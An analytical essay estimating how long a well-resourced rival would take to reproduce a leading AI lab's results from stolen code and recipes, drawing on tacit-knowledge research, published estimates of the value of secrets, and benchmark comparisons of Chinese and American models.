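# How long uncodified training skill delays a well-resourced AI rival

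## What the delay is and when the clock starts

The companies that train the most capable AI models keep much of their method secret, partly for fear that a competitor or a foreign state will steal it. A thief's engineers would still need time to reproduce the original results, and some of what the original team knew may never have been written down. The *absorption delay* is the time between a rival obtaining a lab's code and recipes and getting the same results from them, assuming the rival has enough money and chips. A *recipe* is the written sequence of data, architecture, settings and training stages that produces a model.

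Suppose a rival with enough chips copies a leading lab's entire training repository and starts a run. The run fails after a week, or it finishes but produces a model plainly worse than the lab's, even though the code is the same.

Labs train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text) across trillions of them, while engineers watch its *loss*, a measure of prediction error, go down. *Post-training* makes the model useful. It imitates worked examples, then practises tasks and receives rewards for success, which is called reinforcement learning. Labs also run experiments for both stages, mostly small runs that test one change at a time. The result is a file of learned numbers, the *model weights*. Spending can differ greatly between stages. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*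 estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, plus the cost of experiments.

### What a complete repository can lack

A publicly documented training run resembles the stolen-repository case, except that the team was using its own recipe. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, had a working recipe from its SmolLM2 model when it scaled up to SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that training speed collapsed within hours of launch on 384 chips, first because the storage system kept evicting data and then because of a data loader the team had never used at this scale. A replacement loader made the loss noisy. The next launch looked healthy for two days, but at about one trillion tokens, tests showed the new model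 doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. The chips that shared the model had all started from the same random seed, when each needed its own. The team fixed this with a couple of lines of code and restarted the run.

A thief who copied the repository a month later would have got that fix, but not the habit that caught the bug. The loss curve looked fine, and the team noticed the bug only by comparing the model with saved copies of the older one. It then found the cause within a day because it had already tested nearly everything else. The storage problems were specific to one cluster, and a rival with a different cluster will have different problems.

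Deciding whether to stop a run that looks bad is harder to write down. A run may recover after a jump in loss, or the jump may ruin it. Marin, a project that trains models in the open, saw many such spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Marin reports that some outsiders told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes acceptable. The team carried on because the run recovered quickly and was well ahead of earlier models for the computation used. By Marin's account, the standard remedies made little difference. The spikes became persistent around step 70,000, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). OpenAI's staff face the same uncertainty with far more money at stake. In an interview excerpted on the web page *GPT-4.5*, they estimated that a run looks really bad and then turns out fine about half the time.

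Some of this skill may be becoming unnecessary. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike. If its architecture and optimizer are the reason, anyone can now copy published settings to replace a judgement that people used to make by eye.

Choosing which small experiments to believe is a related problem. Hugging Face's team rules out a change that hurts a small model, but tests a change that helps one for longer before trusting it on the big run. Part of this skill can also be written down, as a forecasting formula that a thief can copy as easily as anything else. Marin announced a predicted final loss of 2.252 before launching a model of 129 billion parameters, and the actual loss was lower, according to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*.

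A rival may also repeat dead ends, because papers report what worked. Tunstall argues in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a Hugging Face lecture, that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Repositories are more informative about dead ends than papers, and run logs are better still, but a log of a failed run often omits why anyone thought it had failed. Repeating dead ends uses a lot of compute. SmolLM3 took 161,280 chip-hours of experiments and debugging on top of 276,480 for the main run.

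It is less clear how much a large team's coordination matters. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI had to train across several clusters at once, and its system architect Amin Tootoonchian described many work streams that had to come together in a short time. The team's tracker initially put the finishing date about two years away. Hugging Face, by contrast, thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Both can be right, because Llama 3 is a known target on known tools, while GPT-4.5 required its team to train at a scale that was new to them. A rival copying the leader's largest run is probably in OpenAI's position, since the scale would be new to the rival even if the leader has trained at it before.

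### What nobody wrote down and what nobody could

*Tacit skill* is know-how that people have from practice but that isn't in their documents or code. *Codified knowledge* is anything written down well enough for an outsider to follow, such as code, configurations, papers and run logs. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge, and economists have since taken it up. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, points out that people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions and adapt them to real conditions.

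The classic evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who followed laboratories copying a new gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or swapped staff with a laboratory whose laser already worked. Twice, people failed after learning from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

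A source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of a laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. Nobody had thought to write down that the tolerances didn't matter much, which would have taken one sentence. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

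The study is small, and rivalry makes its results harder to interpret. The laboratories were competing for prestige and grants, so they tended to answer each other's questions truthfully but volunteer little. Someone who steals AI code gets whatever is in the files without relying on a rival to volunteer it, but can't ask the leader questions.

Collins's later paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that passes through personal contact but that people cannot, or simply have not, set out in words and diagrams. It separates five cases. Experts may conceal a trick or lack the space to print it. They may not realise which variable the other side is getting wrong. There are things they can only demonstrate, and things they do without knowing that they matter. Only the fifth kind, comparable to speaking one's native language grammatically,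 might be impossible to write down in principle, and Collins leaves open whether it is.

Stealing code gives a rival the methods its makers kept secret. If the rival runs the code unchanged, it also benefits from things the makers did without noticing, which a journal article could not convey. The rival runs into trouble when it has to change something, such as the chips, the cluster or the size of the model.

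Concealment can explain much of what looks like missing skill. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. *VAPO* (2025) reports that DeepSeek released the training algorithm and the weights, and that R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1. A team from ByteDance and two universities applied the published algorithm to a 32-billion-parameter model on which DeepSeek had reported results. The team's first run scored 30 on a competition mathematics exam, compared with DeepSeek's 47. According to *DAPO* (2025), the model's answers to a given question had become nearly identical, so it had stopped exploring, and the rewards penalised sound reasoning for being long. After four changes to the method, the model scored 50 with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

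That paper is dated 17 March 2025, about eight weeks after DeepSeek's. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, which a thief with DeepSeek's code would presumably have had on the first day. Eight weeks therefore probably overestimates the absorption delay for this task. But this was a very strong team training a mid-sized model for one exam, and reproducing a frontier run is a much bigger task.

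### Three clocks on one timeline

The absorption delay gets confused with two other quantities, rediscovery time and benchmark lag. An *algorithmic insight* is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build (an *algorithmic secret*, when a lab withholds it). *Rediscovery time* is how long a rival would need to find the same insight without any theft or leak. *Benchmark lag* is the time between a leader's model reaching a test score and a rival's model reaching it. Secrecy lengthens a leader's lead by roughly the rediscovery time minus the absorption delay. Only the benchmark lag can be read off public results, so people are tempted to use it in place of the other two.

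The laser that Collins studied provides evidence on all three. The Canadian defence laboratory that invented it had a first version working early in 1968 and a more sophisticated one by that autumn. Both stayed classified for two years. Most British physicists first heard of the laser from a note in *New Scientist* on 22 January 1970, and the first journal article came out on 15 June. By the summer of 1971, the seven British laboratories had lasers finished or under construction.

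| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in results (the equivalent of benchmark lag) | First working laser, early 1968 | British lasers finished by summer 1971 | Up to about 3½ years |
| Absorption delay | First journal article, June 1970 | British lasers finished by summer 1971 | Up to about 1 year |
| Rediscovery time | The inventors' improved version | A British and a French laboratory's own work on the same design | No more than 6 months |

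The rediscovery figure covers only the improved design. The simpler original had not occurred to either laboratory, and nobody knows how long it would have taken them. The British laboratory was also far ahead of the other six, so subtracting one row from another would compare different laboratories. Even the middle row is uncertain, because the article turned out not to contain enough information to build from, and counting from the first news instead gives 18 months.

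The benchmark lag in AI is also a flawed measure because it mixes several causes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says a lab with less computing power can make its own discoveries, replicate the leader's innovations, or train on the leader's outputs. The last is *distillation*, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as a cheap way for one model to pick up another's capabilities. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that distillation helps Chinese companies follow American ones, but that other factors, including real innovation, matter at least as much. The benchmark lag can therefore be short even when the absorption delay is long, if the rival never needed the leader's recipe.

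### Choosing the start and the finish

An estimator can start the clock at invention, theft or public release. Invention is the right start for measuring a leader's total advantage. Public release is easy to date but comes late, since a lab may use a method for months before outsiders see a model built with it. To measure how long a rival takes to absorb a method, the clock has to start at the theft, or at whatever event gave the rival a usable recipe. The choice of start date makes an extreme difference in Collins's second case. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Moscow group's measurements of how long sapphire crystals ring, but a Glasgow team succeeded in June 1999, only about one year after its first visit to Moscow.

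The delay can be counted as ending when the rival reaches the leader's level at the time of the theft or when it reaches the leader's current level, and the gap between those levels grows quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), puts algorithmic gains at about threefold a year and growth in training computation at about fivefold. *Effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, therefore grows about fifteenfold a year, or nearly fourfold (√15) in six months. A rival that takes six months to absorb what it stole would reach the leader's old level when the leader has nearly four times as much effective compute. Whether the rival then closes that gap depends on its own research, not on absorbing what it stole, so it makes sense to end the absorption delay at the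 leader's level at the time of the theft.

The leader may also have moved to a new *training paradigm* in the meantime. A training paradigm is a broad way of gaining capability, such as pretraining at scale, reinforcement learning for reasoning, or reinforcement learning on long agent tasks. A stolen recipe for the old paradigm may not help much with the new one.

The parts of a delay overlap. Hugging Face ran some of its experiments during the main SmolLM3 run, and a rival's engineers can learn on small models while others adapt the code to new chips. If the adaptation takes three months and the learning takes four, and both start at the same time, the rival waits four months. If its engineers had already had the skill, it would have waited three, so the missing skill added one month, even though learning it took four. The quantity to estimate is this added time, which is how much sooner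 the rival would finish if it had the skill and everything else stayed the same.

A stolen recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress. "Well-resourced" here therefore means that the rival has enough chips for the main run and the experiments (which SmolLM3's ratio suggests add more than half the main run's compute) and can buy or collect the data. Its engineers are good and have trained large models before, but they have not worked at the leading lab. This last condition is somewhat artificial, because a rich rival would try to hire people who had, and four of the twelve transfers of laser know-how that Collins traced involved somebody moving. But a hired expert would bring the tacit skill along, and the delay would then measure how long recruitment takes. The rival also lacks the leader's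 weights. With them, it could run the leader's current model at once, and the absorption delay would apply only to building the next one.

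## Published estimates of what stolen secrets are worth in time

Several published estimates value a leading lab's secrets in months, unspecified "years", dollars or multiples of computing power. With the multiples converted to months, the largest figure is about twenty times the smallest. Most of that spread comes from measuring different things, and almost nobody has estimated the absorption delay itself.

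### Ten to a hundred times the compute

The largest figure comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It argues that American labs' algorithmic secrets could easily be worth 10 to 100 times more compute if the labs defend them. Aschenbrenner expected those labs to be years ahead of Chinese ones by default.

Aschenbrenner based this estimate on a trend and a forecast. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year, with further gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He thought AGI (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work people can) might be three or four years away. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms would improve 30-fold to 100-fold in that time. So the range of 10 to 100 is about two to four years of everything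 the field was likely to discover, assuming that American labs discover it and nobody else does.

Aschenbrenner forecast that this assumption would start to hold. Labs used to publish nearly everything, but by 2024 the leading ones had stopped. He expected them to diverge from each other and from open models. He also expected that everyone would run short of internet text to train on, and that a rival without the new methods for overcoming that shortage would be stuck.

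This is a high estimate of rediscovery time because it almost entirely discounts the rival's own research. It also allows no time for the rival to absorb what it steals. Aschenbrenner compares AI labs with quantitative trading firms, where insiders reckon that an hour of conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out the firm's edge. That hour covers telling the secret but not learning to use it. The same essay says that dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a breakthrough, while a larger number need only the general idea, so presumably the general idea isn't enough to build from.

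### Figures in months

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives a much smaller number, but for a different question. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Shlegeris (2026) imagines a crystal ball that shows what an outsider will know some months from now, and estimates how far ahead it would have to see to be as useful as a job inside a leading lab for someone trying to make AI go well. Shlegeris's median guess is 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the lab staff Shlegeris had asked.

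A rival is in a very different position from Shlegeris, who already hears rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time. The 2.5 months is what a well-connected person would gain on top of that. By this account, the most valuable inside knowledge concerns how labs train models to behave safely and how their managers react to bad news. Knowledge of algorithms is the least valuable, because most of what people know about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on it. A rival trying to train a model would rank these in the opposite order.

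One part of the argument does apply to rivals. Shlegeris doubts that labs have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind despite less compute and worse data. According to a footnote, though, the developers of those models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their algorithms may be further behind than their scores. Shlegeris also recalls that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which tell a lab how to divide compute between model size and data, before DeepMind published them. They had either quickly rediscovered the laws or heard about them. Either way, a thief would have gained little over the other leading labs.

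*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI development scenario *AI 2027*, puts China six months behind what American labs have internally until it steals a model's weights in early 2027. This is a lag in results, and it would match the benchmark lag if labs released every model as soon as they had it.

Dean's scenario implies that something keeps China from making full use of the secrets it steals. Dean expects about 2,000 employees at the leading American lab to have access to its important recent secrets through 2026, with the share actively leaking them peaking at 1%, or about 20 people. Even an amateur might get important insights by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. Yet China remains six months behind until it gets the weights. The cause could be a shortage of chips, time spent learning, or leaks that come in fragments, but Dean doesn't divide the six months among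 them.

In another well-known measure, Dean's forecast defines a lab's protection by how much leaks out of the most useful 10 kilobytes (about 1,700 words of plain text) of information from the past month. The lab fails if a thief gets more than one kilobyte. Measuring leaks by size is sensible, since no firewall will reliably catch a page of notes, but the length of a secret has little to do with how long it takes to use. The four changes that the ByteDance team made to DeepSeek's algorithm would fit in a kilobyte or two, yet finding them took up to eight weeks. A stolen page describing them could have cut this to two days or two weeks, depending on how much testing the team would still have needed before it trusted them.

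Ryan Greenblatt comes closer to a view on absorption in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. Greenblatt expects that if transformative AI comes soon, American labs will have inadequate security, China will steal their models and algorithmic secrets, and the two countries will end up roughly equal. That outcome would make a long delay unlikely. But the predicted theft includes model weights, so the prediction is only weak evidence about stolen recipes alone.

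NDTV's *US and China Clash Over AI Model Distillation Amid Security Risks* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a different route, distillation, can bring Chinese labs "within a few months" of the American frontier.

### Claims of years and of dollars

Neither the RAND study of algorithmic insights nor Dean's forecast estimates how many months a thief would save. In the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft could "compress years of AI progress", but they chose not to quantify the effect of any particular theft. They cite Dean's forecast as an example of quantitative work, but its numbers cover how easily secrets leak and how many people hold them. The RAND team also consulted 20 experts, who rated how feasible various attacks were and how well defences would work, but those ratings couldn't have produced an estimate of absorption delay either.

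Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon a better method replaces them and how soon somebody else finds them. A single estimate in months therefore can't describe both kinds. If an insight lasts six weeks and a thief needs ten to get it working, the theft is worthless. Their example of a longer-lasting method is training models on human preferences. A thief who got hold of it early would have gained no finished model, but would have improved every model it trained afterwards.

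The other estimate in years comes from a lawsuit. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging theft of trade secrets. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* quotes the complaint as claiming that the secrets could save competitors "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". Years of engineering effort are different from calendar years. The engineer joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 in an initial group, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. Twenty people working for the 18 months up to the lawsuit would have put in 30 years of effort. A rival with 1,000 engineers could match that in 11 days if the work divided perfectly, which it would not. In a trade secret suit that xAI brought against OpenAI, OpenAI's *Answer and Affirmative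 Defenses* states that the company doesn't need or want xAI's secrets. Both companies had obvious reasons to value the secrets as they did.

Amodei's best-known figure is in dollars. He said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million may be only a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*. Converting that to time requires guessing what the $100 million would otherwise have bought. If it is the saving on a single training run, the answer depends on the cost of the run. On a $200 million run, Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining GPT-4.5, the secret doubles efficiency, which takes seven to eight months if algorithms improve threefold a year. On a $1 billion run, the same saving is an efficiency gain of about 11%, or just over one month of progress.

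### How fast algorithms and compute are growing

Converting the value of stolen secrets into months requires a growth rate, and estimates of that rate have changed a lot. RAND's figure for algorithms, threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects similar figures, all for the compute or cost needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Each year, the compute for pretraining a language model fell 2.7-fold, the compute for classifying images fell 2.5-fold, and the price of running open models, after removing the effect of better hardware, fell 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8).

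Analyses of more recent models give much faster rates. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the training compute needed for each level of capability fell. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median fall of 16-fold a year across the levels, and 60-fold when Scher weighted the levels by judgement. Overall, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

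Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study behind the threefold figure, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he reviews the published estimates, calls the evidence shoddy, and settles on about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The interval is wide partly because small samples give implausible results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be more than 200 million-fold.

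These faster rates include gains that a thief could not take from a code repository. Ho thinks most of the improvement comes from better training data, including text that stronger models wrote. Some of the rest comes from old ideas that help more as models grow. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage was 6-fold in tiny runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolated to a run with 10²³ operations, the total gain was over 20,000-fold, and most of it came from the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the exact number is unreliable. Both ideas have been public for years, so a rival with enough chips benefits from them without stealing anything.

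The growth of compute is less disputed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, the same rate that RAND uses. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, effective compute would grow fiftyfold a year instead of fifteenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a more cautious tenfold a year, rounded down from 11.25, which is the product of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms.

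### Turning multiples into months

If something grows by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to grow by a given multiple is

months = 12 × log(multiple) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

If progress is threefold a year, a tenfold edge equals 12 × log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 25 months of progress. The table repeats this calculation for other rates. Its last column shows the edge that Shlegeris's 2.5 months would equal at each rate.

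| Yearly growth | What is growing | Tenfold edge | Hundredfold edge | Growth in 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Algorithms, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have it | 25 months | 50 months | 1.26× |
| 10× | Algorithms and data together, Ho | 12 months | 24 months | 1.62× |
| 15× | Effective compute, from 3× and 5× | 10 months | 20 months | 1.76× |
| 20× | Algorithms and data together, Scher | 9 months | 18 months | 1.87× |
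| 50× | Effective compute, from 10× and 5× | 7 months | 14 months | 2.26× |

The 25-month and 10-month figures can both be correct for the same algorithmic advantage. Suppose a leader and a rival have equal clusters, but the leader's algorithms are ten times as efficient. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the leader's researchers took 25 months to build that advantage. The leader's clusters were growing too, so the rival is now where the leader was only 10 months ago. If the rival's clusters keep growing and its algorithms keep improving at the usual rates, it will reach the leader's present level in 10 months without stealing anything. Even if its researchers discover nothing, larger clusters will get it there in about 17 months.

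If theft is worthwhile, this sets an upper limit on the absorption delay. A rival that needs a year to absorb a tenfold edge would do better to continue with its own methods. With Ho's faster rate for algorithms, the limit falls to 7 months. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give an absorption delay, but their warnings make sense only if that delay is much shorter than the time a rival would need without the stolen secrets.

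Below the ceiling, we can infer very little about absorption time from estimates of what the secrets are worth. If the leader has a tenfold edge and growth is fifteenfold a year, a thief who absorbs the secrets in one month saves nine months, and one who takes four saves six. Either would be a serious loss for the leader. Ho's interval for algorithmic growth, from 2 to 50 times a year, also means that a tenfold edge could represent anywhere from 40 months of progress to 7. These figures are too imprecise to reveal a three-month difference in absorption time.

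Converted in this way, Aschenbrenner's estimate is 25 to 50 months and Shlegeris's is 2.5. Much of the gap arises because Aschenbrenner was adding up future discoveries that a rival might lack, while Shlegeris was estimating the value of today's inside information for safety research. They also disagree about whether leading labs know much that their competitors don't. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to widen the gaps between labs within a couple of years. Shlegeris, writing in 2026, sees competition pushing companies to release models soon after training them, and suspects that they hold fewer important secrets than before. Either could be right about the period when AI does most of the research, and Shlegeris also expects labs to become more secretive then.

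Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure secret sauce directly in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they estimated how much of each model's score on a broad knowledge test could be explained by its training compute, release date and developer. Progress shared by the whole field was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year, which is close to the older estimates. The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much.

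Taken literally, the gap between those two companies is 26-fold, or three years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. A three-year gap can't be right for a period that ended two months after DeepSeek matched o1 with R1. The measure includes the effects of a company's datasets and of learning from stronger "teacher" models, as well as its methods, and Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known example of training on synthetic data. Mertens and colleagues also found a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same company, after allowing for release date. A company has its own recipes, so that gap must reflect different purposes, different data or uneven execution. They attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. If so, a rival with ample chips has less to gain from stolen methods than the 60-fold figure suggests, though methods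 would account for a larger share of the differences among mid-sized models.

### How quickly anyone can understand stolen code

The closest thing to a direct argument about the absorption delay is an old forum debate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued by historical analogy that one AI project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress were gradual. A country 30 years ahead of its neighbours in the industrial era would have had a huge advantage. If AI makes innovation 10 or 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 3 years or 0.3 years.

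One person replied that thirty years was plenty of time to understand and copy a leaked industrial technique, but a slower team that got hold of the leader's source code might not learn to use it as skilfully in 3 years, let alone 0.3. The lead Kokotajlo described could then survive even if the code leaked. Another person countered that learning should speed up along with everything else, since automated tests can reveal what code does and a machine can do much of the fine-tuning without anyone knowing the code intimately. That person also acknowledged that if AI can generate new designs quickly, the slow step may be engineers developing an intuition for them, and the other side agreed that this was the bottleneck.

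Which view is right matters a great deal. At fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute, 0.3 years (under four months) is worth a factor of about 2.3. If progress became three times as fast, the delay would be worth a factor of 11 if the engineers still needed 0.3 years, but would stay at 2.3 if their learning sped up threefold too. Nobody in the exchange offered data for either view, and the 0.3 years is simply 30 years divided by 100, not an observation of how long engineers take.

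## How far rivals trail on benchmarks

Public test results show how long rivals have taken to match a leader, but the measured lag depends heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about two months behind the best American models by some calculations and about eight months behind by others.

### How CAISI got eight months

The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a version of *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams in which many students answer questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treated the models as the students and the benchmark problems as the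 exam questions.

1. Run the models on the tasks and record each success and failure.
2. Assume that each model has an ability θ, that each task has a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.
3. Find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, giving each domain equal weight. Because the difficulties are estimated too, models that took different tests end up on one scale.
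4. Stretch the scale so that 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.
5. Plot the models by release date, fit a straight line through each country's record-setters, and read off how many months separate the lines.

V4 Pro scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

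The gaps were by far the widest on three benchmarks. V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they were 46% and 79%. On the three mathematics competitions, the two models scored within three points of each other.

DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks DeepSeek chose, put V4 Pro roughly level with American models only two months old. Tuning to well-known tests could explain part of the disagreement with CAISI's results. V4 Pro was five points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs, but 16 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The gap may also be wider on PortBench because it is harder, since strong models bunch together near the top of an easy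 test. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, even though they are public.

In July 2026 CAISI tested a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That lag is two months shorter than V4 Pro's, possibly in part because the tests changed. The GLM-5.2 results leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests. On the eight benchmarks with results for both models, GLM-5.2 was within about two points of V4 Pro on seven and seven points ahead on the hacking challenges.

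### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have looked at the scores and then picked the tests on which Chinese models did badly. The choice still isn't neutral, because giving hacking as much weight as mathematics is a judgement. A company looking for a cheap coding assistant would weight things differently.

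A badly configured model will also score too low. CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that the model was working properly when answering questions, but weaker evidence that it was working properly on long agentic tasks, where the software around the model matters more and CAISI used the same generic software for every model.

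It also gave every model the same token budget on those tasks, regardless of price. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimates that one long hacking run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A user could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

Outsiders can't check a private test like PortBench, but they can run their own. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares V4 Pro with a model five months older on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the short tasks and almost seven in the simulated attack. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Its results still make it hard to dismiss CAISI's figure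 as a product of American test selection, at least for hacking.

Epoch AI, an independent research group, appears to disagree more. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks and also uses item response theory, but it allows some benchmarks to separate good models from bad more sharply than others. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

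But the two calculations define a match differently. For each day, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not *significantly* better than the best open one. The scores have wide error margins, so an open model can count as level with a leader that is probably somewhat better. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI likens to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If Epoch AI had compared only its best estimates, it would have found a lag of well over four months, probably not far from CAISI's.

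Epoch AI's figure also covers open models from any country. For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China has caught up

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, and found that it cost about a third as much per task. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts were talking about a gap of "weeks".

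In the debate that followed, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that American export controls have slowed China's AI expansion without stopping its development, and that the rivalry is becoming a contest over infrastructure, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. The reported argument does not go as far as saying that China has caught up.

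The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested K3's hacking ability within a week of its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The best American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none of them.

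The other test, the simulated network attack, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, poorly defended company if someone gave it initial access.

The assessment doesn't give K3's lag in months, but we can estimate it at about three to five. K3 beat GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI had equated with that of Opus 4.6, released in February. K3 scored below GPT-5.5, which was released in April and got 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report. The estimate relies mostly on one benchmark, and the institutes call their results preliminary.

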